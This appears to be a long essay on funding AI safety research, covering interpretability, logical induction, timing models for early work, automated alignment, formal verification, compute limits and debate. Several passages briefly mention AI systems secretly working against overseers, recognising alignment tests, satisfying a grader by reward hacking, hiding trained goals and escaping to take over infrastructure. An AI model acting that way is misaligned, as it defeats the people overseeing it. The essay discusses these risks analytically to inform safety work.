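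Olshausen helped to try this on a language model in 2021, but the method became popular in 2023, after two groups showed that it gave readable results. One group, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They found several thousand patterns in a 512-neuron layer of a tiny language model, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. Both groups used *sparse autoencoders*, in which a small network estimates all the strengths in one step. The 1996 method had to search for the strengths separately for each picture, which would have been very slow for billions of examples.

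In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to one of its commercial models and extracted up to 34 million patterns. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. Anthropic has long since replaced the models studied, but the results persuaded many people to work on the method.

Doubts about the dictionaries grew in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a much simpler tool, a single weighted sum of the network's activity, detected harmful requests better than the dictionaries did. The team then cut back its work on dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points could share only about 30 per cent of their patterns, which makes it hard to claim that either had found the network's real concepts.

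The method had some success too. In another Anthropic study that year, four teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. Korbak and colleagues called progress in interpretability promising, but thought reliable tools for overseeing AI would need further breakthroughs.

Single neurons may also turn out to be easier to read than they seemed in 2023. A neuron could have several meanings, as the word "bank" does, and still be readable if the context usually shows which one applies. Researchers would then not need a separate dictionary for much of what they wanted to read, and the 2023 work would seem useful but less fundamental than many thought.

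Olshausen and Field were early by luck, since they were studying eyes and brains. The delay from 1996 to 2023 was 27 years, but large language models didn't exist for most of that time. Their paper was probably not essential either. Also in 1996, the statistician Robert Tibshirani published a method, now standard, that uses the same kind of penalty to choose a few useful variables from many. Engineers then spent two decades improving such techniques for compressing and cleaning up images. As with Gallager's thesis, interpretability researchers would have found what they needed in an active neighbouring field without the paper.

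### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. Anyone who knows the definition of π should then be certain of its trillionth digit. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a 10 per cent chance. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI worked out what could make such probabilities sensible.

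"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. The traders are all the computer programs that can compute their trades reasonably quickly. A reasoner that sets the prices meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

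Suppose a share pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7, and the market keeps pricing such shares at 30 cents for one digit after another. A program that sells every share collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents. It could do this forever, so a market that meets the criterion must lower the price towards 10 cents.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Each day it considers more trading programs, limits what each can lose, and finds prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing. They also proved that such a reasoner has several attractive properties:

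- Its probabilities settle down, and in the end they obey the usual laws of probability.
- It learns patterns in which statements are true well before anyone can prove the statements.
- It learns to trust its own future estimates, which will draw on more calculation.

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It was meant to show that such a reasoner is possible and to give other theorists something exact to work with.

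Logical induction impressed specialists. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. It said the second grant was larger partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. But MIRI's leaders later lost confidence that this kind of research would be ready in time, and in 2024 the institute parted with the team that did it.

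Critics say that the theory describes a kind of AI that nobody is building. Developers train neural networks on examples, and they don't use logical induction to design, train or check them. Ouyang and colleagues politely made a broader complaint, calling earlier alignment research "rather abstract". They preferred to improve existing systems because they could see at once what worked. They also admitted that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with AI more capable than people.

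Working on current systems doesn't guarantee useful research either. A safety group that worked on the leading AI designs of 2010 would have seen deep learning replace most of them within a few years. A general theory avoids that danger but may not apply to any real system.

The theory's defenders never expected developers to run the algorithm. Some of them think progress in AI safety is slow mainly because researchers are confused about basic concepts, and that exact theories reduce the confusion. They also hope to find out when an AI system would preserve its safety properties in the systems it helps to build, and when people could justifiably trust a system that reasons better than they do. A reasoner that provably learns to trust its improved future self is a first step towards both. These questions have become more practical as AI does more of the work of building AI, but so far the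 answers concern idealised reasoners, not trained networks.

MIRI did this work early entirely by design. Of the four cases, it is also the one others would have been least likely to do quickly if MIRI hadn't, because few people had the training and hardly any company had a reason to pay them. Philosophers had discussed uncertainty about mathematics since at least the 1960s without finding such an algorithm. But a long delay would matter only if someone eventually needed the result, and after ten years nobody has shown a practical use for it.

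## How can a funder compare work now with work later?

A funder who suspects that people will one day need a theory like logical induction can pay for it now, or keep the money until the need is clearer. Waiting is often attractive because later researchers will know more about the problem and have better tools. Since about 2014, people who study the risks of AI have argued about when starting early is better than waiting. The prospect of AI that does research has strengthened the case for waiting, at least for some kinds of work.

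### The case for waiting

In a 2014 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against a distant danger does the most good. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

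Other kinds of work, such as training and changing direction, are worth more the earlier they happen. Recruitment can help most of all because recruits bring in others. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He recommended putting more effort into such groundwork over the next decade, and more into research on specific dangers after that.

Ord also saw that some research has to start early because its steps must be done in order, but this was the point in the essay he was least certain of. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

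Ord's advice depended heavily on when human-level AI would arrive. He used a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the danger might come much sooner, before the groundwork had paid off and when hardly anyone had worked on the problem itself. Each hour of direct research would then be worth far more. Ord accepted in a postscript that this "can be a large effect". By his own reasoning, the decade for groundwork has now passed.

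### Hedging against an early date

Cotton-Barratt (2015) quantified his objection in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth a hundred times as much in the first case.

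He compared AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). To find how much more an extra unit of work on the first is worth, he multiplied three ratios and filled them in with the median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later.
- Work done today would be 1.5 times as relevant to it.
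- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total before anyone needed the answer.

The product is 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI seemed much less likely. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about other people's work, that extra work today attracts proportionately more work in future. Under that assumption, work on later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth was somewhere in between, and cautiously concluded that people might be neglecting the early scenarios.

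The guesses varied so much that the lowest figures anyone gave for each ratio produce a result of 0.12, and the highest produce 153. The calculation is a good reason not to ignore early dates, but a funder can't use it to decide how to divide a budget.

It also adds up researcher-years without regard to their order. If the danger is two years away and the solution takes six years of sequential work, an extra researcher may achieve nothing, even if few others are working on it. The hedge makes most sense for problems that a few people could solve quickly, or for which a partial solution is useful.

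### Putting serial work first

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI focuses on which work can be done in parallel and which must be done in sequence. In his imaginary example, making AI safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time. The other 100 come in four pieces, each of which takes 25 years however many people are available. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AI forward by two years makes success impossible, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

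Soares was criticising researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that it also helps alignment. But a funder can draw a more general lesson, which is to start with the work that will take longest because its steps must be done in order. As a rule of thumb, many people can observe the behaviour of current systems in parallel, whereas finding the right concepts may take successive generations of researchers.

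Some readers were not persuaded. One said that the post's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as they do in wartime. A defender answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader doubted that funders could identify the serial work in advance, since they might need the results of the parallel work to do so. Paul Christiano also appears to reject the idea that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research, according to an answer on the forum page *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

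The most important objection in 2026 is that AI might do the serial work too. One reader imagined people aligning a roughly human-level AI well enough for it to help align its successor, and so on. If such a system worked ten times as fast as people, Soares's 25 years of work would take two and a half.

### A model of starting early

Suppose a piece of research takes L years of sequential work. A technological shift occurs after T years, where T is less than L, and makes the research necessary with probability p. After the shift, AI can do such research s times as fast as people.

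If people start now, they complete T years' worth of the work before the shift, and AI does the rest in (L − T)/s years. If nobody starts before the shift, AI has to do all of it, which takes L/s years. The early start therefore brings the result forward by

L/s − (L − T)/s = T/s years

If having the result a year earlier is worth V, the expected gain is p × V × T/s.

Suppose a project takes six years, a technological shift will happen in two years, there is a 20 per cent chance that the shift makes the project necessary, and each year gained is worth $500 million.

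| Speed-up (s) | Ready if work starts now | Ready if work starts at the shift | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 8 years | $200 million |
| 10 | 2.4 years | 2.6 years | $20 million |
| 20 | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | $10 million |
| 100 | 2.04 years | 2.06 years | $2 million |

If the early start costs $10 million, it breaks even at s = 20. The length of the project makes no difference, because a ten-year project would get the same two-year head start. (If the shift comes so late that people can finish first, the head start is the whole project, and L replaces T in the formula.)

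A funder who is unsure about s should average the gains across its possible values, rather than calculate the gain at the average s. Suppose speed-ups of 1, 10 and 100 are equally likely. The average gain is then $74 million, whereas the gain at the average speed-up of 37 is only $5.4 million, about half the cost. Nearly all of the $74 million comes from the case in which AI doesn't help, so an early start is partly insurance against AI speeding up research less than hoped.

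### Deadlines, options and other people's money

In the model, every week of delay counts the same, but some decisions happen only once. Suppose s is 10 and a developer will decide six months after the shift whether to release a dangerous system. Research that starts now will be ready about five months after the shift, while research that starts at the shift will take seven. The gain of about ten weeks would make the research ready in time for the decision. If the decision came after three months, neither would be ready in time, and starting early would not help.

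A funder can also stop partway. Suppose p is either 0.4 or 0, with equal chances, and the first $1 million of work will reveal which. At s = 20, committing all $10 million breaks even on average. Spending $1 million first, and the other $9 million only if p is 0.4, has an expected profit of $4.5 million. Even small early projects can therefore be worth funding for what the funder learns from them. This is also why Ord made an exception for early research that helps people choose a direction.

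Work is also a better bet if it would be useful after any of several shifts. If each of two independent shifts has a 20 per cent chance of making the work necessary in two years, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent, and the break-even speed-up rises from 20 to 36. Post-quantum cryptography benefited from this because AI made it urgent before quantum computers did.

The model also assumes that someone pays for the work as soon as the shift comes. *Giving now vs later for existential risk* calls this money "exogenous spending", meaning what the rest of the world will spend once it takes the danger seriously. If companies see the need coming and start a year before the shift, a funder who starts now gains only one year on them, and the benefit halves. If they never pay, the funder's contribution is worth far more than the table shows. Companies adopted human feedback because it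 improved their products, but they have much less reason to pay for a method used mainly to show that a product isn't safe to sell.

### What AI speeds up least

Running more copies of an AI researcher does little to speed up work that must happen in sequence, because each copy has to be faster or better. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how such limits could slow or even prevent explosive growth, though it adds that AI systems might learn to choose good research directions much faster than people do.

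Some steps take time no matter who does the thinking, as the Covid-19 vaccine trials did. Finding out whether a safety method still works after a year of real use takes a year. AI can speed up some trials by simulating them, but then somebody has to validate the simulation.

AI can help test a proposed standard, but it can't make rival companies agree on one. Regulators and insurers may also want a record of past cases before they trust a new kind of evidence. Faster analysis can't supply that record, just as it can't supply the miles Waymo still needs.

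The gain from starting now depends on how much AI will later speed up the particular steps a funder would bring forward. Suppose a funder could use the first two years of the project for a year of design, which AI will later do 100 times as fast, and a year-long trial, which AI can't speed up at all. Doing both now brings the result forward by 1.01 years, for an expected gain of $101 million. Spending both years on design would gain only $2 million. Where the order of the work allows it, a funder should pay first for the steps that AI will help with least, even if the design work looks more interesting.

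### How soon, and how much faster?

AI companies publish some of the best evidence on s. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. This isn't a speed-up of 3.1, because many of the agents work in parallel and a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a person's. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and says computing power may also increasingly limit progress.

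Its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports faster progress. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves finished models to users.

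METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Judgment has improved less. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

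METR's staff also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3, and that including models from all developers lowers one of its main estimates from 1.9 to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

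Readers of the assessment disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck and thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling without faster growth in computing power is evidence against the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

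The head start in the example is worth $67–100 million if s is only 2 or 3, which easily justifies its cost, but not if progress accelerates so much that s reaches 100. Evidence from 2026 can't settle which is more likely, because s describes research after the shift.

Forecasts of T vary even more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Thomas Kwa's simple model, described in METR's *Notes* in February, puts 99 per cent automation of AI research at about 2032. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. These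 milestones differ, but each could serve as the shift in the model.

| Forecast or target | Date | Head start for a six-year project | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | about 1 year | 10 |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | about 1¼ years | about 12 |
| Kwa | about 2032 | about 5 years | 50 |
| Erdil | 2040 | 6 years (the whole project) | 60 |

The dates range from one year away to more than thirteen, but the break-even speed-up varies only sixfold. Plausible values of s vary by much more than that, so a funder would learn more from good estimates of how AI changes a particular kind of research than from another forecast of when AI will arrive.

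A funder who was sure of a date as late as Erdil's could spend seven more years finding out whether anyone needs the project, start it in 2034, and still finish on time. But Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, AI will have set off explosive growth in its own abilities and surpassed every human expert. Anyone who shares that estimate has reason to start some work now.

Forecasters have also had to revise their views repeatedly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecasts much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.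 Results from the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but Cotra's original guess now looks more reasonable.

Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date and that people should plan a portfolio of work for many possible dates. This is much closer to Cotton-Barratt's hedge than Ord's 2014 advice was.

### Can people safely hand alignment research to AI?

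Most of the evidence on speed comes from research that makes AI more capable. AI may be slower to help with alignment, or people may be unable to trust its results.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating this research safely but could fail in many ways. He wants to try because, if AI develops quickly, alignment may need more thinking in less time than people can supply. He identifies three main dangers: people may be unable to judge the research, the AI may secretly work against them, or they may lack the time and computing power to do the job properly. He would begin with empirical research, where experiments give people something to check.

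In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader replied that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research. Companies can measure progress in capabilities by revenue or chip production, but they have to rely on fallible human judgment to tell whether a system is aligned. They can also recover from a failed attempt to build a better model, whereas a serious alignment failure might be permanent.

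In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many tasks with no clear test of success. For example, an agent may have to judge whether ten reassuring experiments add up to a safe system, and nobody can check its answer the way software tests check code. An honest but mistaken agent could produce a convincing safety assessment that leads a developer to release a dangerous system.

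METR's results partly support this argument, because designing evaluations and weighing philosophical arguments are tasks of this kind. METR ran few tests, and models may soon do better, but people will need a way to tell when they have improved. Checking the agents' honesty is also getting harder. Researchers writing in METR's *Notes* in November found that recent models increasingly recognise alignment tests, often because the setting looks fake.

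OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher to also be able to do alignment research, though it says it can't assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities. In the 2026 talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen predicts that it won't, because automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment and people will lose the ability to oversee so much research. That would give a funder the worst combination, a T shortened by capabilities research and a low s for alignment. If the shift came in one year and the speed-up were 3, starting the project now would still have an expected gain of $33 million.

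Checking time also lowers s. Claude's attack on weakened AES took about a week to find and nearly a month to check. If an expert would have needed a year to find the same attack, Claude's speed-up was about 52 without the checking time and about 10 with it. In the original example, with a shift in two years, an early start loses money if s is 52 and earns back twice its cost if s is 10.

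## Which alignment research might be needed soon and is little funded now?

If checking AI's results takes longer than producing them, research on how to check them may soon be needed. Four candidates are shared formal models and specifications, measurements that could support a limit on AI development, a theory of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system, and ways to judge research that nobody can test directly. Some have attracted enough money or attention in the past year that a funder should check whether they are still neglected.

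### Specifications and shared models

To prove that an AI system will run a power grid safely, somebody must first write a model of how the grid behaves and a specification that rules out unacceptable outcomes.

Suppose a controller corrects the grid's frequency once a second, and x is the error in hertz. Each second the controller halves the error, and then disturbances, such as a factory switching on, add or subtract up to 0.1:

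next x = x/2 + d, where d is between −0.1 and 0.1

The specification is that the error must never exceed 0.5 in either direction. Nobody can try every sequence of disturbances, but checking the range from −0.2 to 0.2 is enough. An error inside this range is at most 0.1 after halving and at most 0.2 after the next disturbance, so it never leaves the range. The range is a *certificate*, like the invariant in a proof about a loop. In a real grid with thousands of variables, a certificate may be very hard to find but still easy to check, and AI can search for it, as it can for proofs about software.

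Even with a valid proof, the grid can be unsafe if the model of it underestimates disturbances. For example, if real disturbances can reach 0.3, the error can grow from 0.2 to 0.4, then to 0.5 and 0.55.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such models and proofs through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The programme's original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only within limits that people could verify mathematically. The planners hoped that if gatekeepers proved profitable in areas such as energy and clinical trials, people would widely agree that powerful AI should operate only behind them.

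AI then advanced faster than the planners expected. They had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper needed, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then programme director, recalls telling colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would probably choose none of the teams. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would soon exist anyway. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They stopped it and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

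Dalrymple was in effect applying the delay test to his own programme. Funders rarely do this so late in a competition, but it was probably the right decision, because general models have since become much better at writing proofs.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, turned ARIA's programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned round of grants for physical systems such as energy networks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Since the change of direction, the programme has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Under ARIA's current call for further proposals, teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate group attacks what they build.

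*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one project that the programme funds, Keystone, which aims to verify the software that serves language models to users. Such software could leak one customer's data to another who shares the same chip. Its correct behaviour is also unusually easy to specify, because a language model's next word comes from a well-defined mathematical function. But Keystone can prove only that the server carries out this calculation correctly, not that the model's advice is safe.

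The tools are closer to the original purpose. Ammann wants one mathematical language for describing systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. She compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, which became the basis of most business databases. This would be enabling research in the strict sense, because people in many industries could build on it. AI may not speed up some of the work much. Engineers have to agree on a model of the power grid, for example, and someone with authority has to decide what risk of a blackout is acceptable.

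Critics doubt that such models can cover the harms people fear most from AI. Nobody can describe how a persuasive message affects its readers, or how a new molecule affects the human body, precisely enough to prove either one safe. Even drones, which are far simpler, don't come with proofs that they can't crash, though their makers would profit from such proofs. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, accepts verification as one approach among several but warns against claiming too much for it. For example, an AI that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as a user writes a short loop that carries out the advice.

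*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a more modest case for verification. Secure infrastructure is useful whatever happens with AI, and an AI that escaped from its developers might find it harder to take over if the power grid had more protection than the threat from ordinary criminals would justify. This is a good reason to fund verification as a way to limit damage, but verifying infrastructure doesn't help anyone find out what an AI system is trying to do.

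Formal methods as a whole are no longer neglected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives specification and verification their own sections, and companies such as Anthropic are paying for proofs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that several philanthropic organisations have recently asked how to fund the field. The harder problem is finding out what existing software should do, because much of this information is scattered through old emails and bug reports, and the people who run the software may not know it.

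Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher at MIT, replied to that post that this problem won't matter much in the long run. Instead of working out the requirements for one old control program in a nuclear power station, he would have AI redesign the whole station around the simpler aim of producing electricity safely. But redesigning power stations will take much longer than attackers need to exploit the existing ones, so somebody still has to recover the old requirements. Another reader noted that some boundaries are easy to specify. For a sandbox, which confines a program, the rule could be that nothing inside may write to a file outside. That makes sandboxes a sensible early target.

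Another gap, much cheaper to fill, is finding errors in the verification tools themselves. The same post describes using an AI model to search five widely used tools for errors that would let them accept false proofs. The search found confirmed errors in four of them, including Rocq, the proof assistant used in Anthropic's work with Theorem. A prize fund for finding such errors would help everyone who relies on the tools. Upkeep is also a gap, since Ammann lists maintaining the open-source tools after 2027 among the programme's unsettled questions.

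### Measuring a limit on AI development

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of two AI companies separately proposed ways to control the pace of progress. Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web covered their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

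The length of such a slowdown is, by itself, a poor measure of its effect. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay, and the AI Futures Project estimated that six weeks without the large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the first word that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n words. Then

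perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity has some advantages as a measure because it changes smoothly as models improve, and a model can't get a perfect score, as it can on an exam.

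Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious for safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting newspaper articles. A developer near the limit would therefore have a reason to do more of the kind of training that taught later versions of o3 to satisfy their grader. A developer could also game the score simply by leaving some kinds of text out of the training data. The model would then predict such text badly, and its overall score would understate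 its abilities.

Regulators could limit computing power instead, which is easier to observe because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. But Kaplan writes that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of three times as much training after one year and 27 times as much after three. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and to do that they would still need a good measure of ability.

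### Inspecting a rival's chips

Companies and governments need a way to check each other's figures without seeing each other's secrets. One method uses chips that run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they ran. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI systems in use, rates this as achievable soon. Cloud providers already have the hardware, but AI companies don't give customers these statements through their usual interfaces. The study therefore recommends turning existing mechanisms into products before inventing new ones.

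It also describes a problem for any agreement that covers only training. Even under a cap on training, developers can often get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. A certificate for each answer would help close this gap, but it needs more research, and *Beyond Training* considers that research more urgent than its current state suggests.

Cryptographic proofs could show that a calculation followed the rules without requiring trust in the chip, but they still take a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured this overhead for running models, fine-tuning a small part of a model, and small-scale training, all of which are far smaller jobs than training a leading model from scratch.

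If an agreement banned training runs spread over several data centres, inspectors could also put passive taps on the optical fibres between buildings and examine a random sample of the traffic. Suppose a forbidden run needs 500 transfers, and inspectors examine 1 per cent of all transfers. The chance that they miss every forbidden one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. This assumes that they know about every data centre and can recognise a forbidden transfer, which is harder if the traffic is encrypted.

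A serious accident could make all this a bottleneck, because governments might want a limit within months and find that nobody could verify one. Some of the work involves physical equipment with long lead times. If designers started in 2027 on a chip that took three years to develop, and data centres then replaced a quarter of their chips each year, it would take until 2032 for half of the chips in use to have the new feature. AI might speed up the design, but owners would still be slow to replace expensive equipment.

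The main argument against funding this research now is that the agreement may never come. Vela Uniform's seismologists could identify underground explosions long before governments agreed to ban them, and ARIA has already stopped counting on early consensus about gatekeepers. Inspection technology could also help a government monitor its own citizens or entrench the companies that meet its standards. But much of the hardware has other uses. Hospitals and banks, for example, want sealed computing to keep their data private.

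Those customers give chip makers and cloud companies a reason to pay for the basic mechanisms, but they give nobody much reason to pay for making a mechanism acceptable to a suspicious rival, such as by letting hostile experts attack it or agreeing on how inspectors would sample traffic. Public funding specifically for this work seems small, though cybersecurity budgets may include some. Two leading companies are now arguing in public about which yardstick to use, so that question is less neglected than it was a month ago. Both companies would be subject to whichever yardstick is chosen, so an independent group should also work on the question.

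### A weaker judge and a stronger system

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018. Suppose an AI adds up a company's million payments and reports a total of £80 million, but the judge has time to look up only one payment. A second AI disputes the total:

1. The first AI splits the list in half and gives a total for each half. The judge checks that the two add up to the figure in dispute.
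2. If that figure is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The second AI picks the half it disputes.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After twenty splits, one payment is left, and the judge looks it up.

If the first AI is honest, all its figures are right and it wins. If it is lying, an honest opponent can follow the false figure down to a false payment. The judge does about twenty additions instead of a million.

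The three researchers proved a much more general result, using ideas from the same work on interactive proofs that produced zero-knowledge proofs. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an astronomically long time.

Real arguments are harder to split into separate parts than a list of payments. In experiments that OpenAI described in 2020, a dishonest debater could present a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. An opponent that has to guess which one of 1,000 steps is wrong will be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The judge can't reject every long and difficult argument, because some are correct.

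In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a possible remedy. The second AI gives each step a probability of being right instead of having to find the faulty step. The first AI must then choose a probability it thinks is too high or too low and argue about it. The researchers proved that an honest AI can win in this version, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter in practice meet this condition.

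This looks like serial work, since each step addressed a problem the previous one exposed. But very few people worked on it in those seven years, so a shortage of researchers may explain part of the delay.

People already struggle to check some of what AI produces, so the situation that the theory of supervision is meant for has partly arrived. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving is chief scientist, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. These range from complexity theory and economics to interpretability, so only part of the money goes to the theory of supervision. That theory had hardly any dedicated funding two years earlier, and it is less neglected now, though it depends heavily on one institute.

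Experiments give debate some support. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story. Judging is harder when the judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning, and that is the situation that matters for supervising a stronger system.

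The proofs also assume that training produces debaters who play well and that the judge makes no systematic mistakes. If most people share a false belief, an honest debater may lose by contradicting it.

AI is getting better at mathematics and may soon prove theorems about debate much faster than people can, which weakens the case for paying people to prove them now. This progress helps less with choosing assumptions that fit real arguments, or with experiments on human judges, which can't go faster than the judges do. A new grant would probably achieve the most by funding those two kinds of work.

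### Judging research that nobody can test

A judge can settle a debate about payments by looking up one of them. Some alignment questions, such as whether a set of reassuring experiments makes a model safe to release, never come down to a fact the judge can check. Even if the release goes well, the dangerous situation may not have come up yet.

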